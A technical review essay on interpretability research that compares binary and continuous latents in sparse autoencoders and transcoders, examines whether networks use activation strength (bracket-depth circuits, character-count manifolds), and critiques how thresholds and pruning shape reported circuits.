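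Quirke and colleagues suggest that the frequent latents hold the information that weak activations would otherwise carry. One of their continuous latents fired inside Python documentation in the top 70% of its activation range and in many other contexts below that. A binary latent can't distinguish strong activations from weak ones, so training may have moved the information in the weak ones to the frequent latents. If so, they suspect, polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, though they can't prove it.

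Their evidence shows that frequent, unreadable latents appeared, but not where those latents' contents came from. They did show that the less readable latents matter to the model. They sorted the binary latents by fuzzing score into groups with about the same number of firings, then switched off one group at a time. All the groups had about the same effect on prediction loss, except two with very high scores, which had a larger effect.

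The reversal also did not appear in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. There, the binary transcoder scored higher on fuzzing, both unweighted (0.88 against 0.78) and weighted (0.80 against 0.66), and on both versions of detection. These figures come from one run of each type of transcoder. The runs also used a different optimizer from most of the smaller model's transcoders, so model size may not explain the difference.

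### A table that disagrees with its text

Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which trains classifiers to recognize concepts from a few latents. They write that the binary transcoders did worse than the continuous ones at first and better only after fine-tuning, which trained the transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions. But in their results, the binary transcoders did better at three of four layers both before and after fine-tuning.

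| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary (Gumbel) | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Each figure is an average over three runs, and some gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, fine-tuning hardly changed the comparison. The Gumbel version divides the latents into *k* groups, turns on the highest-scoring latent in each, and uses a different gradient estimate. It removed the deficit at layer 0, so the deficit probably came from the training method rather than the restriction to on or off.

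Quirke and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend binary latents for most purposes. That is fair if the aim is to reconstruct what the model computes. But the results in their table support using binary latents to detect concepts more strongly than their conclusion does.

### Minimizing the entropy of the code

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, which they revised in 2026, put no limit on the number of latents active on a token. Their autoencoder turns a latent on when its score is at least zero, and its training minimizes

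L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖ + α_e Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + α_c Σ_(i≠j) |cov(bᵢ, bⱼ)|.

Here h is the original vector of activations, ĥ is its reconstruction, bᵢ is the state of latent *i*, and pᵢ is the share of a batch of 512 inputs on which that latent is on. H is the entropy of the latent's state, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A latent that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is always on or always off has an entropy of 0. The formula printed in the paper omits the second term of binary entropy, so it gives a half-on latent only 0.5 bits.

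The last part of the loss penalizes covariance between latents because their separate entropies add up to the entropy of the whole code only if the latents are independent. If two latents are each on half the time and always agree, their entropies add up to 2 bits, but the pair contains only 1, since either latent determines the other. The penalty discourages such pairs, but it can't rule out every dependence. If two independent latents are each on half the time and a third is on when exactly one of them is on, all the covariances are zero and the entropies add up to 3 bits, but the code contains only 2. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the code.

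Cho and colleagues tested their estimate on artificial 2,048-dimensional vectors. They chose *r* orthogonal directions, included each at random with probability one half, and added up the included ones, which gives an entropy of *r* bits. The autoencoder's estimates matched *r* closely, and removing both penalties made them too high. The formula as printed would have given *r*/2 for *r* independent latents that were each on half the time, so the experiments presumably used the full formula. The test is easy because the true features were binary and independent, which is the case in which adding the entropies is correct.

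### More features, with lower scores

Cho and colleagues then compared their autoencoder with several kinds of SAE and a transcoder on Llama 3.2-1B and 3B. A language model (GPT-4.1 for the results below) described what five of the tokens that activate a latent have in common, then judged whether other tokens that activate it fit the description. The table compares their autoencoder with TopK SAEs of the same width.

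| Model and layer | Binary: interpretable latents | Binary: average score | TopK: interpretable latents | TopK: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,449 | 0.439 | 2,763 | 0.445 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,624 | 0.394 | 2,542 | 0.461 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 4,140 | 0.382 | 2,684 | 0.452 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,971 | 0.323 | 2,004 | 0.418 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 6,805 | 0.348 | 2,508 | 0.425 |

The binary autoencoder had the most interpretable latents except at layer 5, where TopK had more. But a latent counted as interpretable if it scored above zero, which takes only one matching token. The test also used no tokens on which the latent was off, so it couldn't detect descriptions that were too broad. The binary latents' average score was below TopK's in all five comparisons. Cho and colleagues attribute this to their method finding additional features that are hard to put into words. When they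 drop the lowest-scoring binary latents, the rest have the highest average score in all three layers they list, but they didn't do the same for the other methods.

### Turning strength into bits

More binary latents don't necessarily mean more concepts. Cho and colleagues note that a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, may be split into several binary features. Suppose a feature has eight possible strengths, from 0 to 7. Seven latents could represent it by turning on at strengths of at least 1, at least 2 and so on, and each would have a clear meaning. Three latents worth 4, 2 and 1 could also represent it, as digits do in a binary number. The latent worth 1 would then be on at strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, and would look meaningless to anyone reading the examples that activate it.

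Both training methods favour the less readable code. It uses 1.5 active latents on average instead of 3.5, which helps when only *k* latents may be on. Its three latents are also independent, and their entropies add up to 3 bits, compared with 5.6 bits for the seven readable latents. Nobody has shown that trained binary latents work this way, but this is one way activation strength could end up in latents that nobody can interpret. Such a latent would fire on half of all tokens only if the attribute were present on nearly every token, as the overall size of the activations is.

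A study of images also suggests that binary codes keep more information when some latents are on very often. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) compared ways of encoding 1,000 handwritten digits with 16 active bits out of 1,024. Its Gumbel autoencoders separated the ten digits best when a few bits accounted for much of the firing, and less well when the bits fired about equally often, which the researchers attribute to a penalty on uneven use. But most methods did better with more even use on another measure, whether an image's nearest neighbours show the same digit. Of the trained methods, binarizing codes only after training did worst on all the measures.

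### Why only one study finds dense latents

Quirke and colleagues found binary latents that fire on more than half of tokens, while Cho and colleagues report none that dense. Their results for continuous latents also differ. Cho and colleagues found dense ones in ordinary SAEs, but Quirke and colleagues found none in their transcoder that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

The most likely reason is that the two studies count different things. Quirke and colleagues count a latent as firing whenever its output is 1. Cho and colleagues count only the ten latents on each token whose states are most unusual, measured by the distance between the latent's state (0 or 1) and its average. They use the logarithm of this distance in place of activation strength, which binary latents don't have. A latent that is on 90% of the time is 0.1 from its average when on and 0.9 when off, so it stands out only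 when it is off. A latent that is on 1% of the time is 0.99 from its average when on. If ten such rare latents are on, a latent that is on half the time can't be counted. Cho and colleagues partly attribute the absence of dense latents to this measure. They ranked the latents of most SAEs by raw strength instead, which allows a latent with generally high values to be counted on most tokens.

The losses differ too. A TopK limit doesn't penalize using the same latent on every token, while the entropy penalty is highest for a latent that is on half the time. But the entropy penalty is the same for latents that are on 10% and 90% of the time, so it doesn't rule out dense latents in general.

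The entropy penalty may also remove information that would otherwise need dense latents. In a compression test on Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues stored only the latents that differed from their usual state, which is enough to recover the whole binary code. Activations rebuilt from that code had cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals, depending on the layer. At 0.68, even a perfectly rescaled reconstruction accounts for only about 46% of a vector's squared length. Reducing both penalties a hundredfold raised the similarities to between 0.75 and 0.86 but made the stored codes larger.

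Width probably doesn't explain the difference. Cho and colleagues used four latents per dimension, while the larger SmolLM2 transcoders used 64. With the same number of latents active on each token, a narrower autoencoder's latents must fire more often. Their sample of 8,192 tokens was small, but easily large enough to reveal a latent that fires on half of them. The continuous path in the skip-transcoders should also have reduced the need for dense latents. The choice of model and activations could still matter, because Quirke and colleagues measured firing rates in the output of one block of a very small model, while Cho and colleagues encoded the full hidden state of larger models.

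The first check needs no new training. Cho and colleagues already compute each latent's average, the share of tokens on which it is on, to find unusual states. Any latent with an average above one half would be a dense latent that their count had hidden.

The next step would be to train both kinds of autoencoder on the same activations, with the same width and no continuous path, and compare their raw firing rates at equal reconstruction error. If only the TopK autoencoder had dense latents, that would point to the loss as the cause. If both had them, that would suggest that binary codes need dense latents to reach that error.

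To test whether the dense binary latents contain the information that weak activations carry in a continuous autoencoder, a researcher would need a continuous autoencoder trained on the same data. They could then try to predict when each dense latent is on, first from the continuous latents' weak activations and then from their strong ones. If Quirke and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the weak activations should predict this better.

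## Does a network use how strongly a feature fires?

An autoencoder may need the strengths of its latents to rebuild a layer's activations even if the network's later layers ignore most of that detail. Quirke and colleagues' binary transcoders raised the language model's prediction loss more than continuous ones, but the two kinds had learned different latents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength. A more direct test is to change the strengths inside a network and see whether its answers change.

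### Turning every node into a switch

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran this test at OpenAI on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They had trained the networks on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of 20 tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote to close a string, they isolated a small circuit that could still do the task. Its nodes are neurons and the individual channels through which layers read and write. They then restricted each node's output to two values:

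ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

To find starting values for ℓ and r, they tried three cuts, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest observed activation to its highest. For each cut, ℓ was the mean of the activations below it and r the mean of those above. They kept the cut that harmed performance least. For example, if a node outputs 0.1, 0.3, 2.0 and 2.4 on four inputs, all three cuts give ℓ = 0.2 and r = 2.2. This is less disruptive than binarizing at zero, because each node gets its own cut and its "off" value, ℓ, can be any number.

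A step has no useful gradient, so training introduced it gradually, which is known as annealing. Each node began with its ordinary output and blended in an S-shaped curve that grew steeper until it became a step. Inputs equal to ℓ or r stayed unchanged throughout. The blend depended on a temperature of (1 − progress)⁵, where progress runs from 0 to 1. The temperature fell to 0.33 a fifth of the way through training and to 0.03 by halfway, so the nodes were close to switches for the whole second half.

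Every circuit started with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. Guessing at random between the two possible tokens would give 0.69. Gao and colleagues found that they could often binarize a task's circuit, though the results were very noisy. They plot the loss after binarization as an average over all tasks, so the plot doesn't show how much each task's loss changed.

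Networks with more parameters but the same number of nonzero weights tended to be easier to binarize. So did networks of the same size with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger and harder to read. Gao and colleagues give no reason for the second trend. One possibility is that a larger circuit can use several nodes to represent a quantity, like the digits of a binary number, whereas a network with few connections may have to represent it by how strongly one node fires. But circuit size can't be the whole explanation, because adding parameters without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and still helped. Comparing circuits of equal size would show whether having more nonzero weights helps in some other way.

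### Layers that learn without strengths

In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) trained networks with a single hidden layer that is usually much wider than the input. The layer keeps only its highest-scoring units, at most 10% of the total, and a final layer adds up their weighted outputs. In the binary version, each of these units outputs 1 instead of its score.

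On 73 classification tasks, the median difference between the two versions was no more than 0.05 percentage points at any width. Statistical tests ruled out a median loss of 0.4 points or more, though correcting for testing eight widths raised that threshold slightly. On 48 regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, binarizing reduced the explained share of variance by 0.010 to 0.038. Binarizing an ordinary ReLU layer caused larger losses, about 0.4 points in classification at the two largest widths and 0.015 to 0.068 in regression.

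Which units are active can carry a lot of information, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 units out of 100. A classifier also only has to give the right class the highest score, so it can tolerate small errors in its output, whereas a regression network can't.

These networks learned their binary codes from the start, so the experiment shows that a network can work without activation strengths, but not that a network trained with them ignores them. Asghari and colleagues scaled every input to the same length, which removed differences in overall size before the layer could use them. They also tested transformers and an image network, but kept the active units' strengths in those.

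### A circuit that stores depth as strength

The clearest evidence that a network uses how strongly a feature fires comes from the same weight-sparse networks that Gao and colleagues could often binarize. In one task, the network must decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit for this task with seven nodes and four connections.

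1. Each token that opens a list activates an "open bracket" detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives all the tokens so far nearly equal weight, so it computes the detector's average over the text. It writes this average to one channel, whose strength represents the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 converts the depth into a yes or no. It weighs the depth signal against an attention sink, a learned constant that takes up the head's attention when other scores are low. The head's output is large only for nested lists, and it makes the network predict two closing brackets.

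The third step works as a threshold because of how attention turns scores into weights. If a single token with score *s* competes with a sink of score *b*, the token's weight is

e^s/(e^s + e^b) = 1/(1 + e^(b−s)).

This is about 2% when *s* is 4 below *b* and about 98% when it is 4 above.

The averaging in the second step weakens the depth signal as the text gets longer. Suppose the detector outputs 1 on an open bracket and 0 on everything else. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average also falls to 0.05, and the circuit treats it as flat.

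Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then produced it in the complete network, which closed long nested lists with only one bracket. The errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list raised the average and caused the opposite error. Ordinary dense networks of similar ability also made the long-list error. They may use the same averaging, but the shared error doesn't prove it.

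Binarizing this circuit would do little harm if the cut matched the network's own threshold. But a cut at zero would mark both flat and nested lists as "on", hiding the distinction the circuit makes. Gao and colleagues note that the depth channel has three meaningful levels, which correspond to text outside any list, in a flat list, and in a nested list. A channel in their string-closing circuit also has three levels. It is positive inside double quotes, negative inside single quotes, and near zero outside strings. One cut is enough to choose the closing quote, but it can't distinguish all three levels.

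### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a task with far more than three levels in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well, although it receives text as tokens and has to work out how many characters they contain.

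The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and found ten latents that respond to the number of characters in the current line. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. For most character counts, two or three latents are active, and their relative strengths give the position. If one latent peaked at 45 and the next at 55, for example, equal strengths would indicate a count of about 50.

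They also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A curve or surface that represents a continuous variable is called a feature manifold. The activations reconstructed from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced only the part within the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break.

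A curve lets the model keep 150 counts distinct at similar overall strength. Along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the highest counts would need very large activations. The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond most when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match.

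The model therefore represents the count mainly by a direction, not by the overall strength of its activations. The strengths of the individual latents still matter because together they specify that direction. If we recorded only which of the ten latents are on, we could distinguish at most 19 stretches of the line, because ten ranges have 20 endpoints. If the stretches were equal, each would cover about eight characters, and using the middle of a stretch as the count would give a typical error of about 2.3 characters.

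Even with that error, on-or-off latents might preserve most of the precision available in the model's early layers, since classifiers that predicted the count from those layers were typically off by about five characters. But reconstructing activations from latents of fixed strength would also replace the smooth curve with a few separate points, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't test how that would affect the later heads.

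The latents' role was also hard to see from examples. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by measuring their activations at controlled positions. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found that latents in open models had similar hill-shaped responses to position, and that automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

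### Why one curve becomes many latents

An SAE can lower its loss by dividing a curve among more latents, even when fewer could reconstruct it perfectly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed this by training SAEs on points from a circle. With more latents, each fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly.

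This happens because a latent pointing straight at a point on the circle incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two latents that combine to reach it. On a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, but a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A latent pointing straight at that point would need a strength of only 1. If *N* latents are evenly spaced around the circle, the average total strength for exact reconstruction is tan(π/N)/(π/N). The table also gives the average squared error when only one latent may fire at a time.

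| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average total strength | Average error with one latent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Both measures improve with more latents, so a limit on the number of active latents encourages the same division as an L1 penalty does. A researcher who labelled the 24 latents separately would report 24 features even though the data contain one continuous variable.

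Extra latents on a common curve may also leave fewer for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the *i*-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curve with *n* latents falls as n^−β. If every feature is such a curve and β is smaller than α, the number of features an SAE with *N* latents finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve and the others were either on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents found about three million features, and nearly all its other latents went to the curve.

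Michaud and colleagues' own experiments give reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, since features usually vary in intensity.

The flat border of a ReLU latent probably explains the result. Suppose a latent fires when the input's strength along its direction exceeds 0.9. A point at distance 1 from the centre activates the latent if it lies within 26° of that direction. At distance 2 the limit widens to 63°, and at distance 0.5 no point activates it. The latent therefore can't cover the same narrow arc at every intensity. TopK selects latents by their relative scores, so TopK latents may not have this limitation. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not TopK.

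### Curves in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same division in SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They collected activations for continuous concepts such as temperature, colour, age and year, then measured how many latents an SAE needed to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as the number of latents rose well above the manifold's number of dimensions, even though a manifold that lies in three dimensions could in principle need only about three latents. The SAEs had spread each concept over many partly redundant latents, most of which responded to a limited range of values.

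Most SAEs represented years using some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. On-or-off latents of this kind could identify 1987 as "1980s" and "ends in 7" without recording how strongly each one fired. So an SAE may divide a continuous variable finely enough for binarization to preserve it, but the resulting list of features shows little about how the network arranges the years.

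The researchers also moved the model's activations gradually along a manifold, for instance from low temperatures to high ones, and the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This is evidence that later layers respond to intermediate values, but it is weaker than the evidence from character counting. A network computes with mostly smooth functions, so its outputs can change smoothly even between positions it doesn't normally distinguish.

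On-or-off states turned out to be useful for finding which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues recorded each latent *i* as sᵢ = +1 when on and −1 when off, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires, and J_ij measures the direct link between latents *i* and *j*. The link is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, as latents covering separate parts of one curve do. In a test with three latents from each of three manifolds, these links grouped the latents more clearly than correlations between their firing strengths did. The test was small, but it suggests that binarization can help identify which latents cover a curve, even if finding a position on the curve requires firing strengths.

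Individual latents differed considerably between SAEs, but the SAEs' codes agreed closely on points from the same manifold. The number of "year features" a researcher finds therefore depends largely on the SAE.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) change what a latent can represent so that they don't have to divide the curve. Each latent multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, and combinations of latents can describe curved shapes. For example, x² + y² adds two such products and has the same value everywhere on a circle centered at the origin. The latents have no sharp border between on and off, but each gives the same output for an input and its negative, so it loses the input's sign.

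### How to test for magnitude

Strength seems to matter most when the network has to track an amount, such as nesting depth, the space left on a line or a number it must predict. Position in a text may be another example, since Gao and colleagues found attention channels that grow steadily so that the network attends more to recent tokens. Strength seems to matter less for choosing a quote mark or a class label. But on-or-off features may not be enough even for a yes-or-no answer, because the bracket circuit and the line-break mechanism both compute an amount before making a binary choice.

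A researcher can test whether a network uses how strongly a latent fires by replacing the latent's activations with two values, as Gao and colleagues did for nodes, and measuring the change in the network's behaviour. The network's weights should stay fixed, since retraining could create a different mechanism that doesn't depend on firing strength. If the latent comes from an SAE, the baseline should be the SAE's ordinary reconstruction, so that existing reconstruction error isn't attributed to binarization.

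The harm from binarizing is easier to interpret as a fraction of the harm from removing the latent altogether, the same scale that Heap and colleagues used for reconstruction error:

(L_two − L_full)/(L_zero − L_full).

L_full is the loss with the latent's ordinary strengths, L_two is the loss with only two values, and L_zero is the loss with the latent set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5, binarizing the latent raises the loss 20% as much as zeroing it. Repeating the test with three or four values would show whether the network needs a continuous strength or only a few levels, as in the bracket circuit.

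Researchers need to test latents that share a curve as a group, because when only one changes, the others may compensate. They also need to look at the predictions that depend on those latents. Few tokens are followed by a line break, so an average over ordinary text could hide serious damage to character counting.

Causal scrubbing, a method for checking explanations of networks, provides a stricter test. If only the on-or-off state matters, a latent's strength on one input should be interchangeable with its strength on any other input where it is on. Unlike replacement with two fixed values, this test uses only strengths that the latent actually takes. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass this test on some tasks but not others.

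## How do yes-or-no cuts shape the circuits that are reported?

Before Gao and colleagues could test a circuit by swapping activations, they had to decide which nodes belonged to it. Researchers usually decide this by scoring each node or connection by its effect on some behaviour, keeping those that score above a cut, and checking whether the kept parts still produce the behaviour. The scores are real numbers, but each node or connection ends up either in the circuit or out of it.

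### From scores to a circuit

The check usually compares two inputs. In a test of grammar, the "clean" input might be "The book on the table" and the "corrupted" one "The books on the table". Researchers run the clean input but hold every connection outside the circuit at the value it had on the corrupted input. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the circuit's faithfulness as

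Q_circuit / Q_network,

where Q measures how far switching from the corrupted input to the clean one shifts the output towards singular verbs. A perfect score is 1. If the network shifts by 0.60 and the circuit by 0.54, the score is 0.9. If the network shifts by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.05, the score is 5, although the circuit is now closer to the network in absolute terms. On one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 connections missed a perfect score by 0.27 and a larger one missed it by about 80. They conclude that such extreme scores usually come from sentences on which the network itself barely reacts.

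ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) finds a circuit by removing connections from the full network. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the method, it removes a connection whenever doing so keeps the output measure within a set tolerance of the full network's value. If either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other, so the circuit depends on the order of testing. It also depends on the tolerance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ruled out settings that kept less than 80% of the model's accuracy or gave a circuit outside an expected range of sizes, then chose one of the remaining settings for each model by hand.

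ACDC reruns the network for each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each connection's activation between the clean and corrupted inputs by the gradient of the output. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the inputs. EAP and EAP-IG can rank connections differently. Suppose the input x moves from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). Connection A carries x², which later layers square, so it adds x⁴ to the output. Connection B carries x, which later layers multiply by 0.8.

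| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 1 | 0.8 |
| EAP, gradient at the corrupted input | 0 | 0.8 |
| EAP, gradient at the clean input | 2 | 0.8 |
| EAP-IG, average gradient | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.8 |

A researcher who could keep only one connection would wrongly choose B under two of these methods. Wu and colleagues score connections by conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point. They prove that when the connections' contributions simply add up, conductance always ranks the connections correctly, while EAP-IG's score sometimes does not.

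Cutting connections by weight size can also remove ones that matter, because helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, according to a 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Removing the 70% of connections with the least measured effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01.

### Learning which nodes to keep

Researchers can also let training choose the circuit. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), did this for connections. Gao and colleagues did it for nodes in their weight-sparse networks, as follows:

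1. Give every node a mask parameter between −1 and 1. A step function turns it into a yes or no, which applies to all prompts and all tokens.
2. Freeze each excluded node at its mean activation over the pretraining text. This is called mean ablation.
3. Train the mask parameters to reduce the task loss plus a charge for every included node. Training uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step's gradient, as some binary autoencoders do.
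4. After training, search for the number of nodes that brings the task loss to exactly 0.15. This number sometimes differs a lot from the one that training reached.
5. With the mask fixed, rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to reduce the loss.

They repeated the training with 256 combinations of settings for each model and task.

The target loss of 0.15 is also a cut, since a stricter target gives a larger circuit. But at any given loss, circuits in the weight-sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network of similar ability, so this comparison doesn't depend on the target.

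The recalibration in step 5 can make a circuit with weak outputs look nearly as good as the full network. Suppose a circuit always favours the correct one of two tokens, but by only 0.5 in the output scores. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.47. Multiplying its scores by four reduces the loss to 0.13 without changing any decision. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether recalibration is principled in general.

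They use mean ablation because holding nodes at their values on a paired prompt can hide part of a circuit. In one task, the network must keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the nodes that copy the name have the same values on both, and freezing them does no harm. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes. Mean ablation is still a lenient test compared with causal scrubbing, which would require the circuit to work when excluded nodes take any value they had during pretraining. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy.

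Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reimplemented the method on small models of English stories and found that it could produce circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

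Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun matches the first name. The sentences used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

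Drori mostly set excluded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but now suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The model's final normalization step also helped the circuits by amplifying weak outputs, much as recalibration does. Freezing that step at its original scale made the circuits much larger. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence by itself, though these results don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand.

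### Intersecting binary activations

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) binarizes the activations of a weight-sparse Python model that OpenAI released, rather than scoring connections. It does this to find units dedicated to 43 kinds of Python syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print".

1. Run 50 short programs for each pairing of a syntax construct with a built-in, and record the 2,048 outputs of each layer's block of neurons at the last token.
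2. Count a unit as on if its output, ignoring the sign, exceeds ε.
3. For each pairing, keep the units that are on in at least C% of the programs.
4. For each construct, keep only the units that survive with every built-in. For each built-in, keep those that survive with every construct.
5. Build a comparison mask from programs that contain the keyword but not the construct, such as "x = 42 # break". Units outside this mask count as concept-specific.

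Pairing 43 constructs with 63 built-ins should give 2,709 pairings, but Wilam gives the product as 1,276. If 1,276 is the number used, the average construct was paired with about 30 built-ins rather than 63.

The table shows the average concept-specific share, in percent, for all nine combinations of ε and C.

| ε | Syntax, C = 20% | Syntax, C = 50% | Syntax, C = 80% | Built-ins, C = 20% | Built-ins, C = 50% | Built-ins, C = 80% |
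|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Wilam's abstract highlights a much higher figure, 62.5%, for six single-statement constructs, such as "break" and "import", at layer 5 with ε = 0.5 and C = 80%. Their masks contained 16 units in total, 10 of them concept-specific. With ε = 0.001, the share for the same group and layer was 30.4%.

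Wilam argues that binarization suits this model because most of its outputs are exactly zero. Those zeros come from a cut that Gao and colleagues built into these networks, which keeps roughly the largest quarter of the values at each such point and sets the others to zero. Whether a unit is on therefore depends on the other units' values. Later layers receive the same zeros, so a threshold just above zero records a distinction that exists in the network.

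The higher thresholds have no such justification. At C = 20%, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 raised the syntax share from 1.6% to 8.5%, so many nonzero outputs must lie between those two thresholds rather than well clear of zero. The masks also discard sign and strength, which matter in similar networks. The string-closing circuit uses sign, and the bracket-counting circuit uses strength.

The ranking is more stable than the percentages. Syntax constructs had a higher share than built-ins at all nine settings, although the ratio of the two shares ranged from about 3 to more than 30. C makes almost no difference once ε is 0.1 or more, so the nine settings amount to about five separate checks.

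Wilam also reports that all 106 masks contained at least one unit at every setting. Raising ε or C can only remove units from these masks, so the result at the strictest setting implies the others. Wilam correctly points out that random masks of the same density would have nothing in common after so many intersections. If each mask held a random quarter of the 2,048 units, the expected number of units shared by all the masks would fall to one half after six masks.

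But a unit that is always on survives intersection over any set of programs, and one such unit would be enough to keep all 106 masks from being empty. The counts at layer 5 suggest this may have happened. The number of units shared with the comparison mask is, in total, 6 for the six single-statement constructs, 23 for the other 18 constructs with keywords, and 36 for 34 built-ins, or roughly one each. Wilam has released the masks, so anyone can check whether it is the same unit. A fairer null would divide the programs into random groups of the same sizes and repeat steps 3 and 4. This would preserve how often each unit fires, and syntax would not explain any units that survived.

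The concept-specific units are harder to dismiss, because the comparison mask should remove units that are always on. However, the two sets of programs differ in more than the construct. The program "x = 42 # break" ends inside a comment, so a unit that responds to the end of an ordinary statement could be mistaken for one specific to "break". Programs with neither the keyword nor the construct would help rule this out. Wilam acknowledges doing no causal tests. Switching off the concept-specific units, and separately an equal number of similarly active units, would show whether the network uses the concept-specific ones for the construct.

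### How much circuits change

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured the effect of the cut alone by using one set of scores per prompt and pruning the connections in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits, measured as the intersection over union of their connections, was about a third. Some combinations paired a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and others did the reverse, so the choice of combinations partly explains the low overlap.

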